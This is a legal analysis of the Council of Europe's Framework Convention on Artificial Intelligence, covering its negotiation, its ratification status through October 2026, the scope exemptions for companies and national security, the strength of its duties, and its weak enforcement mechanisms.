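# Assessments of the Legal Force of the Council of Europe's AI Convention

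## What the Convention is and whether it is in force

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is an international treaty on how states should govern artificial intelligence. Article 1 aims to ensure that everything done with an AI system, from design to decommissioning, is "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". Each Party (a state or organisation bound by the treaty) must adopt or maintain laws or other measures to that end. When the Council of Europe adopted the text, it called the Convention the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, and most later writing repeats the phrase. Lawyers disagree about how much the treaty binds its Parties.

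The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, though all 27 EU countries are members. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which every member has joined and which the European Court of Human Rights applies. The organisation drafts treaties, and each state then decides whether to join them. By contrast, the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, binds companies directly and needs no ratification.

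Work on the Convention began in 2019, when the Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments sit, set up a temporary committee, CAHAI, to find out whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. CAHAI adopted its feasibility study on 17 December 2020. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), took over in January 2022 and negotiated the text. The CAI published a first version, the Zero Draft, on 30 June 2022 and three more drafts during 2023. *The Difficult Road to the Framework Convention*, by the CAI's chair (Hernández Ramos, 2025), recounts that the Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024 at a ceremony in Vilnius.

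All 46 Council of Europe member states negotiated the Convention, along with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Their individual positions are largely unknown. Stoyanova (2025) reviewed the public record in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* and found that the plenary papers reveal no state's position and that the drafting group met in confidence. She reports an allegation that American involvement weakened the safeguards and led to the exclusion of civil society. Her comparison of the drafts supports part of this allegation, showing that the level of protection fell and that the substantive changes appeared in the July 2023 draft. The record does not show which government asked for those changes.

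The secrecy also makes the treaty harder to interpret. Where the wording is vague, lawyers may turn to the preparatory papers, but these are thin. The Explanatory Report, a commentary adopted with the Convention, fills some of the gap, though its opening lines state that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the text. Stoyanova treats it as a supplementary aid under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties between states. It is evidence of what the drafters meant, but a reader may still conclude that the text means something else.

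### Framework convention or convention

According to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s CAHAI adopts feasibility study on AI legal framework*, the feasibility study considered two alternatives to a new treaty, which were adding a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights and modernising older treaties on cybercrime and data protection. A new treaty could be either an ordinary convention or a framework convention. According to Stoyanova, an ordinary convention imposes more concrete obligations and gives rights to people and companies, while a framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves states considerable discretion in carrying them out.

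Suppose an automated system refuses someone a welfare benefit. An ordinary convention might entitle that person to have an official re-examine the case within thirty days. A framework convention would more likely require the state to provide some effective way of challenging such decisions, and let the state choose the method. Both obligations are legally binding, but it is much harder to show that a state has broken the looser one.

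Calling the Convention a "framework" does not make it voluntary. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, describe framework conventions in general as multilateral law-making treaties that set up a two-step process of regulation. Typically, a first treaty fixes principles and institutions, and later agreements add the detail. The Convention's preamble provides that further instruments may supplement the text on specific issues. But it does not oblige states to negotiate any, and without them the Convention's terms would stay general.

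Stoyanova sets out three reasons CAHAI's study gave for the looser form: detailed obligations for AI could be premature, states would be more willing to commit themselves, and rigid regulation might obstruct innovation. The concern about prematurity has proved reasonable, since CAHAI finished its study almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, and detailed rules written for the systems of 2020 would soon have needed revision. The point about innovation is more contested. Hernández Ramos calls the supposed choice between regulation and innovation false and self-serving. On that view, the concern is at most an argument against rigid rules, not against binding ones. The evidence on states' willingness is mixed so far, as twenty had signed the Convention by October 2026 but none had ratified it.

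### Signature, ratification and entry into force

The Convention's "legal force" can refer to four separate questions: whether the treaty is in force, what it covers, how precise its duties are, and who checks that states perform them. For example, once enough states have ratified the Convention, it will bind its Parties, and only them, however general or precise its wording is. Much of the argument about the Convention is between people who are answering different questions.

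The Convention's main critics are legal scholars and civil society groups, who object to its vague duties, wide national discretion and weak enforcement. Its defenders include Hernández Ramos and Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, who both took part in the drafting. Defenders see the Convention as a common legal baseline that states outside Europe can join. Stoyanova takes a position between the two groups. She finds that the negotiators lowered the level of protection but denies that abstract duties are necessarily weaker.

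Of the four questions, only whether the treaty is in force has a yes-or-no answer. A state normally joins a treaty like this in two stages. It first signs, which approves the text and signals that it intends to join. It then ratifies, usually after its parliament has agreed, and so consents to the obligations. A state that has only signed has a limited duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Even after a state ratifies, the treaty's main obligations do not bind it until the treaty enters into force.

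Under Article 30, the Convention can enter into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after three full months have passed, as the Council of Europe (2025) explained when Canada and Japan signed.

If the fifth ratification arrived on 15 December 2026, and three of the five came from member states, the three months would end on 15 March 2027 and the Convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027. If only two came from member states, the three months would not start until a third member state ratified.

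Because of the delay, the Conference of the Parties, which is to follow up on the treaty, has no Parties to convene, and states that took no part in the negotiations cannot join yet. According to a Treaty Office note (Council of Europe, 2025), the Committee of Ministers may invite such states only after the treaty enters into force, and only if the existing Parties agree unanimously.

### Who has signed and who has ratified

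The Dutch government keeps a public register of treaties, the Dutch Treaty Database. Its entry for the Convention, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, showed the following on 23 October 2026.

| Signatories | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe member states: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | 15 | 0 |
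| Other states: Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | 5 | 0 |
| European Union | 1 | 1 |

The only ratification, by the EU, took place on 15 May 2026 in Chișinău, during a session of the Committee of Ministers (Council of Europe, 2026). It counts towards the five ratifications required, but not towards the three that must come from member states, because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe. In October, the Convention therefore still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

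France, Germany and the other EU countries are missing from the table because, under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), "only the Union should become a party". EU governments approved the ratification through this decision. The ministers reasoned that the Convention largely overlaps with the AI Act and other EU law, so only the Union has the power to conclude it. (The Council of the European Union is an EU institution and has no connection with the Council of Europe.)

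The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each of its countries. If it doesn't get them, the Commission should propose that those countries join alongside the Union. But the Conference will settle its voting rules only after the Convention enters into force, so this fallback cannot help bring it into force. Unless the EU changes its position, the three required ratifications have to come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. Fifteen of those have signed, all except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye.

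Before anyone had ratified, Hernández Ramos expected the first ratification to prompt many others, because only those that have ratified may help write the Conference's rules of procedure. Five months after the EU's ratification, no state had followed. The incentive may be weaker than he supposed, since the Conference has twelve months from entry into force to adopt its rules, and a government that expects others to be slow to ratify loses little by waiting.

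More ratifications may have come in since 23 October, but because of the waiting period they cannot have brought the Convention into force by early December 2026. Four ratifications on 24 October would have led to entry into force on 1 February 2027. The Dutch Treaty Database has sometimes taken about a month to record a signature, according to its log of changes. Even allowing for a month's delay in recording ratifications, the earliest possible date is 1 January 2027.

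Some web pages nevertheless describe the treaty as already in force. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), an article on the website of the AI auditing firm BABL AI, was updated in August 2025 to say that the United Kingdom, France and Norway had ratified the Convention and that it would enter into force on 1 November 2025. This is wrong, because none of the three has a ratification on record and France has not even signed. Stoyanova's article, published in December 2025, still found no ratification by any state. The Council of Europe's own page on the Convention can also confuse readers, though less seriously, because it lists the EU under "Parties". The EU has consented to be bound, but strictly a treaty has no Parties until it is in force.

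Some published counts of signatories include the 27 EU member states, none of which signed individually. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Rotenberg, 2025) gives 37 signatories as of January 2025, adding the 27, on whose behalf the Union signed, to the ten states that had signed by then. Hernández Ramos counts 36 states on the opening day in the same way, adding the 27 to nine individual signatures. These totals are a defensible measure of how many countries the Convention would reach, since the EU will apply it in all 27 through the AI Act and other EU law. They are misleading as a guide to entry into force, however, because none of the 27 can supply one of the three missing ratifications.

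AlgeriaTech's *Why This Treaty Is Different from Everything Before It* gives a larger figure of more than 50 signatories in addition to the 27 EU countries. The register lists far fewer. The most likely source of the figure is the negotiations, in which 57 states took part (the 46 Council of Europe members and eleven non-members). Several of these states, including Australia and Mexico, have never signed.

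## What states may leave out: private companies and national security

Article 3 of the Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) determines which uses of AI the treaty covers in a state that ratifies it. It applies the whole treaty to public authorities, gives states a choice about private companies, and exempts national security, national defence and most research to differing degrees. Critics say that this frees companies and security services from the treaty's obligations. That criticism is overstated for companies but closer to the truth for national security, mainly because no body under the treaty can enforce the limits on that exemption.

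### Public authorities and their contractors

Article 3(1)(a) requires each Party to apply the Convention to the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors "acting on their behalf". In the Explanatory Report, the Council of Europe (2024) defines "public authority" to include public bodies at every level, from municipalities to supranational organisations, and private persons who exercise official powers. Article 3(1)(a) also covers companies that provide public services under contract.

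Suppose a city hires a company whose software picks out benefit claims for fraud checks. Article 3(1)(a) covers both the city's use of the software and the company's work on it. If the company sells the same software to a bank for screening loan applications, only the looser rule in Article 3(1)(b) applies.

Federal states can narrow this coverage through the only reservation the Convention allows. Under Article 33, they may reserve the right to take on obligations in line with their internal division of powers. The central government must still apply the Convention, but on matters that belong to the constituent states it may only have to inform them of its provisions, give a favourable opinion and encourage them to act. This could matter a good deal in a country like the United States, where state and local bodies do most of the policing. The Dutch Treaty Database listed no such reservation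 on 23 October 2026, though signatories can still make one when they ratify.

### What states owe for other companies

For companies that act on their own account, Article 3(1)(b) provides that each Party "shall address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. When it signs or ratifies, each Party must also file a declaration explaining how it will do this. It can either apply Chapters II to VI, which contain the treaty's principles and its rules on remedies and risk management, or take "other appropriate measures". It may amend the declaration at any time.

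A Party may decline to apply Chapters II to VI to companies, but it must still address the risks that companies create. The Explanatory Report adds that the Party must adopt or maintain measures against those risks, not merely acknowledge them. Many critics therefore overstate the law when they describe this option as an exemption. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study from the think tank Global Public Policy Institute, refers to "exemptions of most private sector activities" and expects them to limit the treaty's effectiveness.

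Under the same paragraph of the commentary, however, a Party may need no new legislation and may use voluntary measures. A state's only measure might be a voluntary code that asks employers to test hiring software for bias. If that state had chosen to apply Chapters II to VI, it would also have to ensure that rejected applicants could get enough information to contest a decision, at least where human rights were at stake. Because it chose "other appropriate measures" instead, it can argue that the code is sufficient. Another Party could object that a code few employers follow is not "appropriate", because the treaty aims at full consistency with human rights. Article 3 contains no test for settling this dispute. Companies are therefore not exempt, but on the Explanatory Report's reading a state could meet its duty without imposing any binding rules on them.

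### The bargain over companies

The clause is a compromise between an opt-out model, in which the treaty would have covered companies unless a state exempted itself, and an opt-in model, in which it would have covered them only if a state chose to include them. The drafting group met in confidence, so the fullest account of who wanted what comes from Hoxtell's interviews, supplemented by press reports. That account relies on participants' recollections.

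According to this account, EU officials wanted the opt-out, which matched the AI Act, then still under negotiation. They argued that leaving companies out would undermine the treaty. The United States said from the start that it could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI and for companies working for public agencies. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and President Biden's executive order on AI, which the Trump administration later rescinded, applied largely to federal agencies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the American position.

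Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in prevailed, which is true in the sense that no state has to apply the treaty's detailed provisions to companies. But Article 3(1)(b) imposes a duty on every Party and makes each one declare its choice, whereas under a pure opt-in, a state that did nothing would have no obligations regarding companies. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, secured the declaration requirement. The United States could sign without openly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty.

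Industry seems to have expected little change. Hoxtell reports that American companies did not think the treaty itself would lead to new rules for them. She also reports that companies' attendance at plenary meetings fell considerably after the July 2023 draft, in which Stoyanova found the substantive changes. European companies had less reason to worry about the treaty because they would have to comply with the AI Act anyway.

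### Objections to the draft and to the final text

Civil society groups campaigned against the compromise while the text was still being negotiated. AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (5 March 2024) demanded that the treaty cover the public and private sectors equally and that negotiators reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. AlgorithmWatch's press release, *The Council of Europe's Convention on AI*, reports that more than 90 civil society groups backed the letter, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), the Conference of INGOs (which represents international NGOs at the Council of Europe) and several members of the European Digital Rights network.

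The letter came six days before the last round of negotiations. It criticized the public draft, most likely the one the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December 2023 after the second reading. AlgorithmWatch feared that the treaty either could not apply to companies at all or would let states choose whether it did. The final text is close to the second outcome, except that a state that chooses not to apply the detailed provisions to companies must still address the risks. The letter's first demand was therefore not met, since coverage is unequal, but the adopted text is not the "blank check" for companies that the letter warned about.

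Marc Rotenberg and his Center for AI and Digital Policy signed the letter, but he now defends the Convention, so a signature does not show what a signatory thinks of the treaty today.

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of members of national parliaments, regretted in its April 2024 opinion that the treaty does not cover public and private actors equally. The negotiators had finished the text by then, but the Committee of Ministers had not yet adopted it. The objection applies in full to the adopted Convention.

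### Three declarations compared

By 23 October 2026, only three of the 21 signatories had declared how they would deal with companies, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The other 18, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, can wait until they ratify to do so. It is therefore unknown whether the states that insisted on flexibility will use it.

Norway filed its declaration on the day the treaty opened for signature. Its single sentence commits Norway to applying Chapters II to VI to private actors. This is the most complete commitment of the three, but it names no law or authority that would carry it out. A later Norwegian government could also withdraw the commitment by amending the declaration. The drafters expected states that start with the looser option to develop their approach over time, but nothing in Article 3 prevents a state from switching to that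 option later.

When Ukraine signed the convention in May 2025, it chose "other appropriate measures" but did not name any. Its declaration repeats the treaty's wording almost exactly, so other governments cannot tell from it what Ukraine will do. Article 3 requires a Party to specify "how it intends to implement this obligation", and the Explanatory Report presents the declarations as a source of legal certainty and transparency, but a declaration like Ukraine's provides little of either. If other states accept it as sufficient, the Commission will have gained little in the negotiations.

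The EU's declaration, filed with its ratification in May 2026, falls between these two. Like Norway, the EU promises to apply Chapters II to VI to companies, but "through the implementation of" the AI Act, and it adds that other EU law may contribute. The Council of the European Union's decision approving the ratification is stricter, since it provides for implementation "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. In practice, the Convention will affect companies in the EU only as far as EU law already applies to them.

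The European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026) lists the AI Act, the EU's data protection regulation (the GDPR), non-discrimination law and rules on product safety and liability, and describes the Convention as an international baseline that EU law already exceeds. This claim is persuasive for what the AI Act calls high-risk systems, for which companies must meet binding requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. It is less clear for other systems, because the Convention covers any AI activity that could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, while the AI Act's heaviest requirements apply only to listed categories. The declaration also refers to companies that market or use AI systems in the European Union, which may leave out systems that European companies develop only for export.

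### The effect of the AI Act's amendment

The AI Act has changed since the EU made its declaration. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes the regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 as the Act's first substantive amendment. The declaration cites the Act by number and its wording stays the same, but what it provides to people affected by companies' AI has changed in several ways.

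The largest change in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is to delay the main requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI for recruitment, education and credit assessment. The requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products are delayed until 2 August 2028.

The regulation also clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market. If a company first sells a recruitment system in November 2027, it can keep selling copies after December without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

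Another amendment loosens a duty on employers that use AI. They must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of it, whereas the original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level. But the regulation also adds bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans apply to systems meant to produce such material and to those whose providers fail to take reasonable safeguards against it.

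None of this puts the EU in breach, because the Convention is not yet in force. If it entered into force on 1 April 2027, the EU would have to apply the treaty's principles fully to companies for eight months before the AI Act's main rules on recruitment and credit systems applied. The GDPR and non-discrimination law would have to cover those systems until then. They may be enough, since the Convention lets Parties rely on existing general laws. The EU would then have to defend its record by relying on those laws rather than on the AI Act, which its declaration puts first.

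### Research and defence

Article 3(3) excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory that trains a diagnostic model on synthetic records would normally fall outside the Convention. If it tested the model on real patients and the results influenced their treatment, the Convention could apply. Hoxtell reports that civil society groups wanted firm obligations from the earliest stage of research, and that governments resisted for fear of stifling innovation.

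The exclusion is limited, because under the Explanatory Report a system that later becomes available is expected to comply in principle with the Convention, including in its design and development. It is unclear, though, whether a developer that uses an unreleased model only inside its own business has made it "available for use".

National defence is the only complete exclusion. Article 3(4) sets no conditions on it and uses language from the Council of Europe's Statute, which places defence outside the organisation's scope. The open letter's demand on defence therefore had little chance of success. The Explanatory Report notes that other international law still applies to military AI.

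### National security

Under the national security clause, Article 3(2), a Party "shall not be required to apply" the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but it may choose to do so. The Council of the European Union overlooks this choice when it describes such activities as "excluded from the scope of the Convention". The clause also applies "with the understanding" that these activities respect applicable international law, including human rights obligations, and the state's democratic institutions.

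The two main negotiators swapped roles on national security. According to Hoxtell, the United States wanted the Convention to cover it. US officials reasoned that governments that disregard human rights, such as China's, could then join only by accepting limits on their security services. The EU's member states were insisting that the AI Act leave national security to them, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the Convention. The United States eventually gave way.

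Stoyanova reports an allegation that American involvement weakened the treaty. Hoxtell's account supports that allegation on private companies but contradicts it on national security. The narrower position largely prevailed on both issues.

The Conference of INGOs (CINGO) argued against an exemption in 2023. Its *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* points out that human rights treaties already deal with national security. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states restrict certain rights on that ground if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. CINGO wanted the AI treaty either to copy this approach or to leave national security out. It rejected the reply that the European Convention would apply anyway, because that treaty does not bind the United States, Canada, Japan or other states outside Europe.

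Under the proviso, security services must still comply with whatever human rights law binds their state, so calling Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption" is wrong if it means they may ignore human rights. But the proviso adds no common standard. A Council of Europe member must respect the European Convention, and its residents can take a case to the European Court of Human Rights. For Canada or Japan, "applicable" law means the treaties they have already joined, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has its own tests for security measures. The proviso therefore doesn't resolve CINGO's concern about states outside Europe.

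The Explanatory Report also limits the exemption to activities that actually relate to national security, and keeps ordinary policing within the Convention. AlgorithmWatch had worried that governments would use the term to cover facial recognition in public places, border control and the scanning of social media profiles. Police who use facial recognition to find a robbery suspect should be within the Convention, while an intelligence agency that uses it to follow a foreign spy can be outside. Cases such as counter-terrorism policing are harder, because the same system may serve both policing and national security. The Explanatory Report keeps a dual-use system within the Convention insofar as its intended uses are unrelated to national security. However, Article 3 does not define national security, so each government will make the first judgement about its own activities.

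The Convention provides few ways to correct that judgement. Parties must report on how they give effect to Article 3(1)(a) and (b), but Article 24 does not require them to report on their use of the security exemption. The Conference of the Parties may make recommendations on how to interpret the treaty. Two Parties in dispute must seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means, and no court has automatic jurisdiction.

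National oversight bodies might do more, since Article 26 requires them to monitor compliance with the Convention's obligations. A government could argue that the exemption's proviso is only an "understanding" and creates no obligation of its own. But the proviso may be better read as a condition, so that a state that breaks human rights law in a security operation can no longer rely on the exemption. The Explanatory Report gives this reading some support, since it states that such activities "must" comply with international law.

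The Conference would be the natural place for the Parties to agree on that reading, but EU governments have instructed the Commission to refrain from "discussing or taking any position on" AI activities related to national security at the Conference's meetings.

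## What the duties require and who checks them

Articles 4 to 16 set out what a Party must do where the Convention applies. They cover human rights and democracy in general, seven principles such as transparency and privacy, remedies, and risk management. Nearly all use the word "shall", which marks a binding obligation in a treaty. But the words that follow "shall" differ a great deal, and so does how hard it is to prove that a state has broken the duty.

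### From "shall ensure" to "is called upon"

The table ranks the main formulas from the firmest to the weakest.

| Wording | Articles | Example of what the state must do |
|---|---|---|
| "shall ensure" | 15(1) | Make effective safeguards available to people whose human rights an AI system significantly affects |
| "measures to ensure" | 4, 8, 9, 11, 14(1) | Have adequate transparency and oversight requirements in place (8) and make someone accountable for harm (9) |
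| "seek to ensure" | 5(1), 15(2), 16(3) | Try to see that people know when they are dealing with an AI system (15(2)) |
| "as appropriate, measures to promote" | 12 | Encourage reliability as far as it thinks appropriate |
| "is called upon to enable, as appropriate" | 13 | Consider setting up supervised environments for testing AI |

Article 15(2) requires states only to seek to ensure notification, as "appropriate for the context". If a ministry's chatbot was presented as a human official, the government could reply that it had sought to ensure notification by issuing guidelines, or that notification was not appropriate in that context. The state's position would be hard to defend if the duty were to "ensure" notification. Article 13 does not use "shall" at all and is closer to a recommendation.

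Even the firmer articles rarely specify how a state must comply. Most require it to "adopt or maintain" measures, which the Explanatory Report says can be new or existing laws, administrative measures, non-binding guidance or court decisions. A country with good data protection and administrative law might therefore ratify the Convention and change very little. In a country with weak law, a critic would have to show that the existing requirements are not "adequate", a term that Article 8 does not define.

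### Human rights law as the standard

Article 4 requires measures to ensure that AI activities are consistent with a state's existing obligations to protect human rights. The Explanatory Report states that the drafters did not intend to create new obligations. It describes the task as each Party reviewing its human rights laws and institutions and making sure that they can cope with AI. A government that has never done this would have some work to do. But if police in a Council of Europe member state used facial recognition in breach of the right to private life, they would already be violating the European Convention on Human Rights, and Article 4 would only add a second breach of the same standard.

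Article 4 also refers to human rights obligations in domestic law, which may add a little more. The Explanatory Report limits such references to cases where national law protects people better than international law does. In those cases the article arguably turns the higher national standard into an international commitment, though the state could still lower that standard by changing its law.

In its feasibility study, CAHAI warned that the broad wording of existing rights can make them hard to apply to AI, and it proposed spelling out what those rights require. Stoyanova measures Article 4 against that study and concludes that the article does not make these requirements any more concrete.

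Stoyanova also finds the Explanatory Report's commentary on the duty confusing. The report calls it "an obligation of result and not an obligation of means", which would normally mean that a state must achieve an outcome and not merely try. She objects that the outcome cannot be the prevention of all harm, because human rights law does not hold a state responsible for every harm. Courts ask whether the state knew or should have known of the risk, and whether it was reasonable to expect it to act. She infers that the drafters were unsure how demanding the duty should be, or could not agree.

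A simpler reading is that Article 4 demands whatever a state's existing obligations demand, since the passage requires a result "in conformity with" them. Some of those obligations require an outcome and others only reasonable effort. This reading removes the contradiction, but it supports Stoyanova's main point that the article adds no detail.

### Risk assessment and bans

Article 16 is more specific, requiring measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks throughout a system's life. These must include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. Hoxtell counts the requirement to assess impacts among the few things civil society groups won in the negotiations. A state with no procedure for documenting the risks of public AI systems would clearly be in breach, whereas clear breaches of most of the principles are hard to identify.

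The paragraph on bans, Article 16(4), is much weaker. Where a Party considers certain uses of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, it must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures". A government must therefore consider banning live facial recognition in public squares only if it finds that use incompatible with these principles, and even then it may choose stricter authorisation rules instead. The Convention itself bans no uses of AI, whereas the AI Act prohibits certain practices outright. The Explanatory Report leaves both the finding of incompatibility and the choice of measure to each Party. It adds that states should consider bans only for unacceptable risks and should review any bans regularly.

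The CAI developed a risk assessment guide called HUDERIA. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides the work into four elements: an analysis of the system and its context, consultation with people it may affect, an assessment of how severe and likely the harm would be, and a plan to reduce it. The Committee of Ministers approved the methodology in February 2025 and the first supporting materials a year later.

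HUDERIA is voluntary, and its introduction rules out using it to interpret the Convention. Whether a state follows it therefore does not determine whether the state complies with Article 16. Hoxtell reports that the Council of Europe has tested it with members and observers and trained 100 participants from 30 countries in June 2025. He expects it to make national practice more consistent, but governments may adapt it or use only parts of it, which limits that effect.

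### What the negotiators removed

Earlier drafts were more demanding. The Zero Draft and its February 2023 revision gave rights to the "AI subject", meaning the person a system affects, including rights to see the relevant records, to have a human review a decision, and to know that one was interacting with AI. According to Stoyanova's comparison, the July 2023 draft dropped the AI subject and these rights. Some of their content survives. Article 15(2) deals with notification, and the Explanatory Report gives human review as an example of the safeguards that Article 15(1) requires. But the Report is not authoritative, so its example supports a claim far less well than a right in the treaty would.

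The Zero Draft also graded risks, separating "significant" risks from unacceptable ones. States would have banned some systems with unacceptable risks outright. They would have banned others, fully or partly, only if nothing else could reduce the danger. The negotiators dropped these levels early, and the public record does not show why. The adopted text instead requires states to match their measures to the severity and probability of harm.

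For people who deal with public authorities, the most serious loss is probably the test of necessity and proportionality. Article 6(2) of the Zero Draft required states to ensure that public-sector AI had an appropriate legal basis and that someone had carefully considered beforehand whether its use was necessary and proportionate. Stoyanova reads this as assuming that any public use of AI interferes with human rights. The February 2023 revision limited the test to interferences by systems that "substantially" informed a public authority's decisions, and the July draft removed the test.

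The European Convention on Human Rights applies a similar test, but only once someone has shown an interference with a right. Under the Zero Draft, a city that wanted to rank families for child-protection visits would have had to justify the system in advance. Article 16 of the adopted text requires risk assessment, but a family would have to show that the ranking interfered with its private life before the city had to prove that the ranking was necessary.

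Stoyanova also criticises a threshold in the articles on remedies. Article 14(2) requires documentation of systems that could "significantly affect human rights", and enough information for affected people to contest decisions. Article 15(1) requires safeguards where a system "significantly impacts" the enjoyment of human rights. According to the Explanatory Report, lesser effects do not trigger these duties, and each Party judges what is significant. Stoyanova points out that human rights law generally requires a remedy even for minor interferences, and that only the strength of the procedure varies.

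The threshold limits what the Convention adds but removes no existing remedy. Article 21 preserves people's other rights, and the general duty to provide remedies in Article 14(1) does not depend on how significant the effect on rights is. Someone whose privacy an AI system slightly infringes can still use whatever procedures she had before. But she may lack the information she needs to use them, which is the problem Article 14(2) was meant to solve.

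### Whether general duties are weak duties

*Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024), a guest article by ECNL for the digital rights network EDRi, argues that the adopted text's imprecise wording of states' obligations raises serious questions about legal certainty, enforceability and effectiveness. ECNL was one of the groups behind the 2024 open letter. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* quotes ECNL's Francesca Fanucci calling the principles and obligations "overbroad and fraught with caveats".

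This criticism fairly describes several articles. For example, it would be very hard to say when a state had done too little to promote reliability under Article 12. The criticism fits less well where the Convention requires states to document risks, submit reports or set up independent oversight, because anyone could see whether they had done so. More precise wording would not fix the lack of enforcement, since even an exact duty is difficult to enforce if nobody can order the state to perform it.

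Stoyanova compares the Convention with the AI Act to argue that general duties need not be weaker. The Act lists sensitive areas such as asylum, but exempts a system used in one of them from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A system may qualify because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. A tool that summarises asylum files might therefore be exempt, even though the decision that follows could determine someone's life. The Convention does not sort systems into categories first, so its general duties would still apply to the tool if it could interfere with human rights.

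That gives the Convention wider coverage but not stronger duties. Parona (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI and the EU AI Act*, describes how the AI Act's requirements are enforced, including through complaints to market surveillance authorities, a right to an explanation of certain decisions, and fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. The Convention leaves penalties to each state. Stoyanova acknowledges that, like the AI Act, it also offers a way to avoid its duties, because the word "significantly" in Articles 14 and 15 raises the same problem as the AI Act's "significant risk".

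Her other argument is that courts can make the principles more precise. The European Court of Human Rights regularly consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention. In some contexts it might treat the principle of individual autonomy in Article 7 of the AI Convention as support for a right to refuse an AI decision, which the AI Convention does not grant. Hoxtell likewise expects national judges to use the AI Convention as a benchmark.

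The argument is somewhat circular, because the Convention relies on human rights law for the content of its duties, yet Stoyanova finds that how human rights law applies to AI is still unsettled. Judges looking to the Convention for guidance will find mostly general principles. The Explanatory Report is more helpful in places, such as its suggestion to explain a decision by listing the factors the system used. Courts could plausibly develop the law, at least in Europe, but this will depend on which cases reach them and may take many years.

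### Who checks compliance

Rotenberg supports the Convention but describes implementation and enforcement as the next critical steps. At the international level, other governments check each Party's compliance. Under Article 24, each Party must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. If the Convention entered into force on 1 April 2027, the first reports would be due by 1 April 2029. The article sets no interval for later reports and lets the Conference decide their format.

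Under Article 23, the Conference may also discuss problems and help settle disputes. Its recommendations on interpreting the treaty are not binding, although, according to the Explanatory Report, Parties are expected to take them into account in good faith. Neither article expressly empowers the Conference to declare a state in breach or impose a penalty.

Much will depend on the Conference's rules of procedure. Its members must adopt these by consensus, so a single government could block a demanding reporting system. Hoxtell expects the first states that ratify to set the standard for disclosure. Detailed public reports would let civil society groups compare a government's promises with its conduct, but they might discourage other states from joining. Article 23 mentions public hearings "where appropriate" but does not require them.

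The Convention has no court and no body to hear complaints from individuals. Article 29 leaves disputes between Parties to negotiation or other peaceful means. Two Parties may bring a dispute to the Conference if both agree, but its role is only advisory. A government would also have to care enough about how another state treats people to start a dispute.

Continuous supervision therefore falls to national bodies. Article 26 requires each Party to have one or more "effective mechanisms" that are independent and impartial and have the necessary powers, expertise and resources. The Zero Draft had called for "national supervisory authorities", whose procedures could lead to a ban on a system. Stoyanova traces how the negotiators weakened this proposal: they dropped the possibility of bans in the February 2023 draft, replaced "authorities" with "mechanisms" in the July draft, and removed the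 reference to supervision in the December draft.

Losing the link to bans matters more than the change of noun, because a mechanism must still be independent and have real powers. The Explanatory Report allows oversight units inside government bodies if they are sufficiently distant from those they oversee. Stoyanova adds that the report does not require similar distance from private companies. Under Article 26, these bodies oversee the Convention's obligations "as given effect by the Parties". If a government has implemented a duty narrowly, its oversight body may feel bound to apply the narrow version. Hoxtell also expects some smaller states to lack the money for effective oversight and some larger ones to do the minimum.

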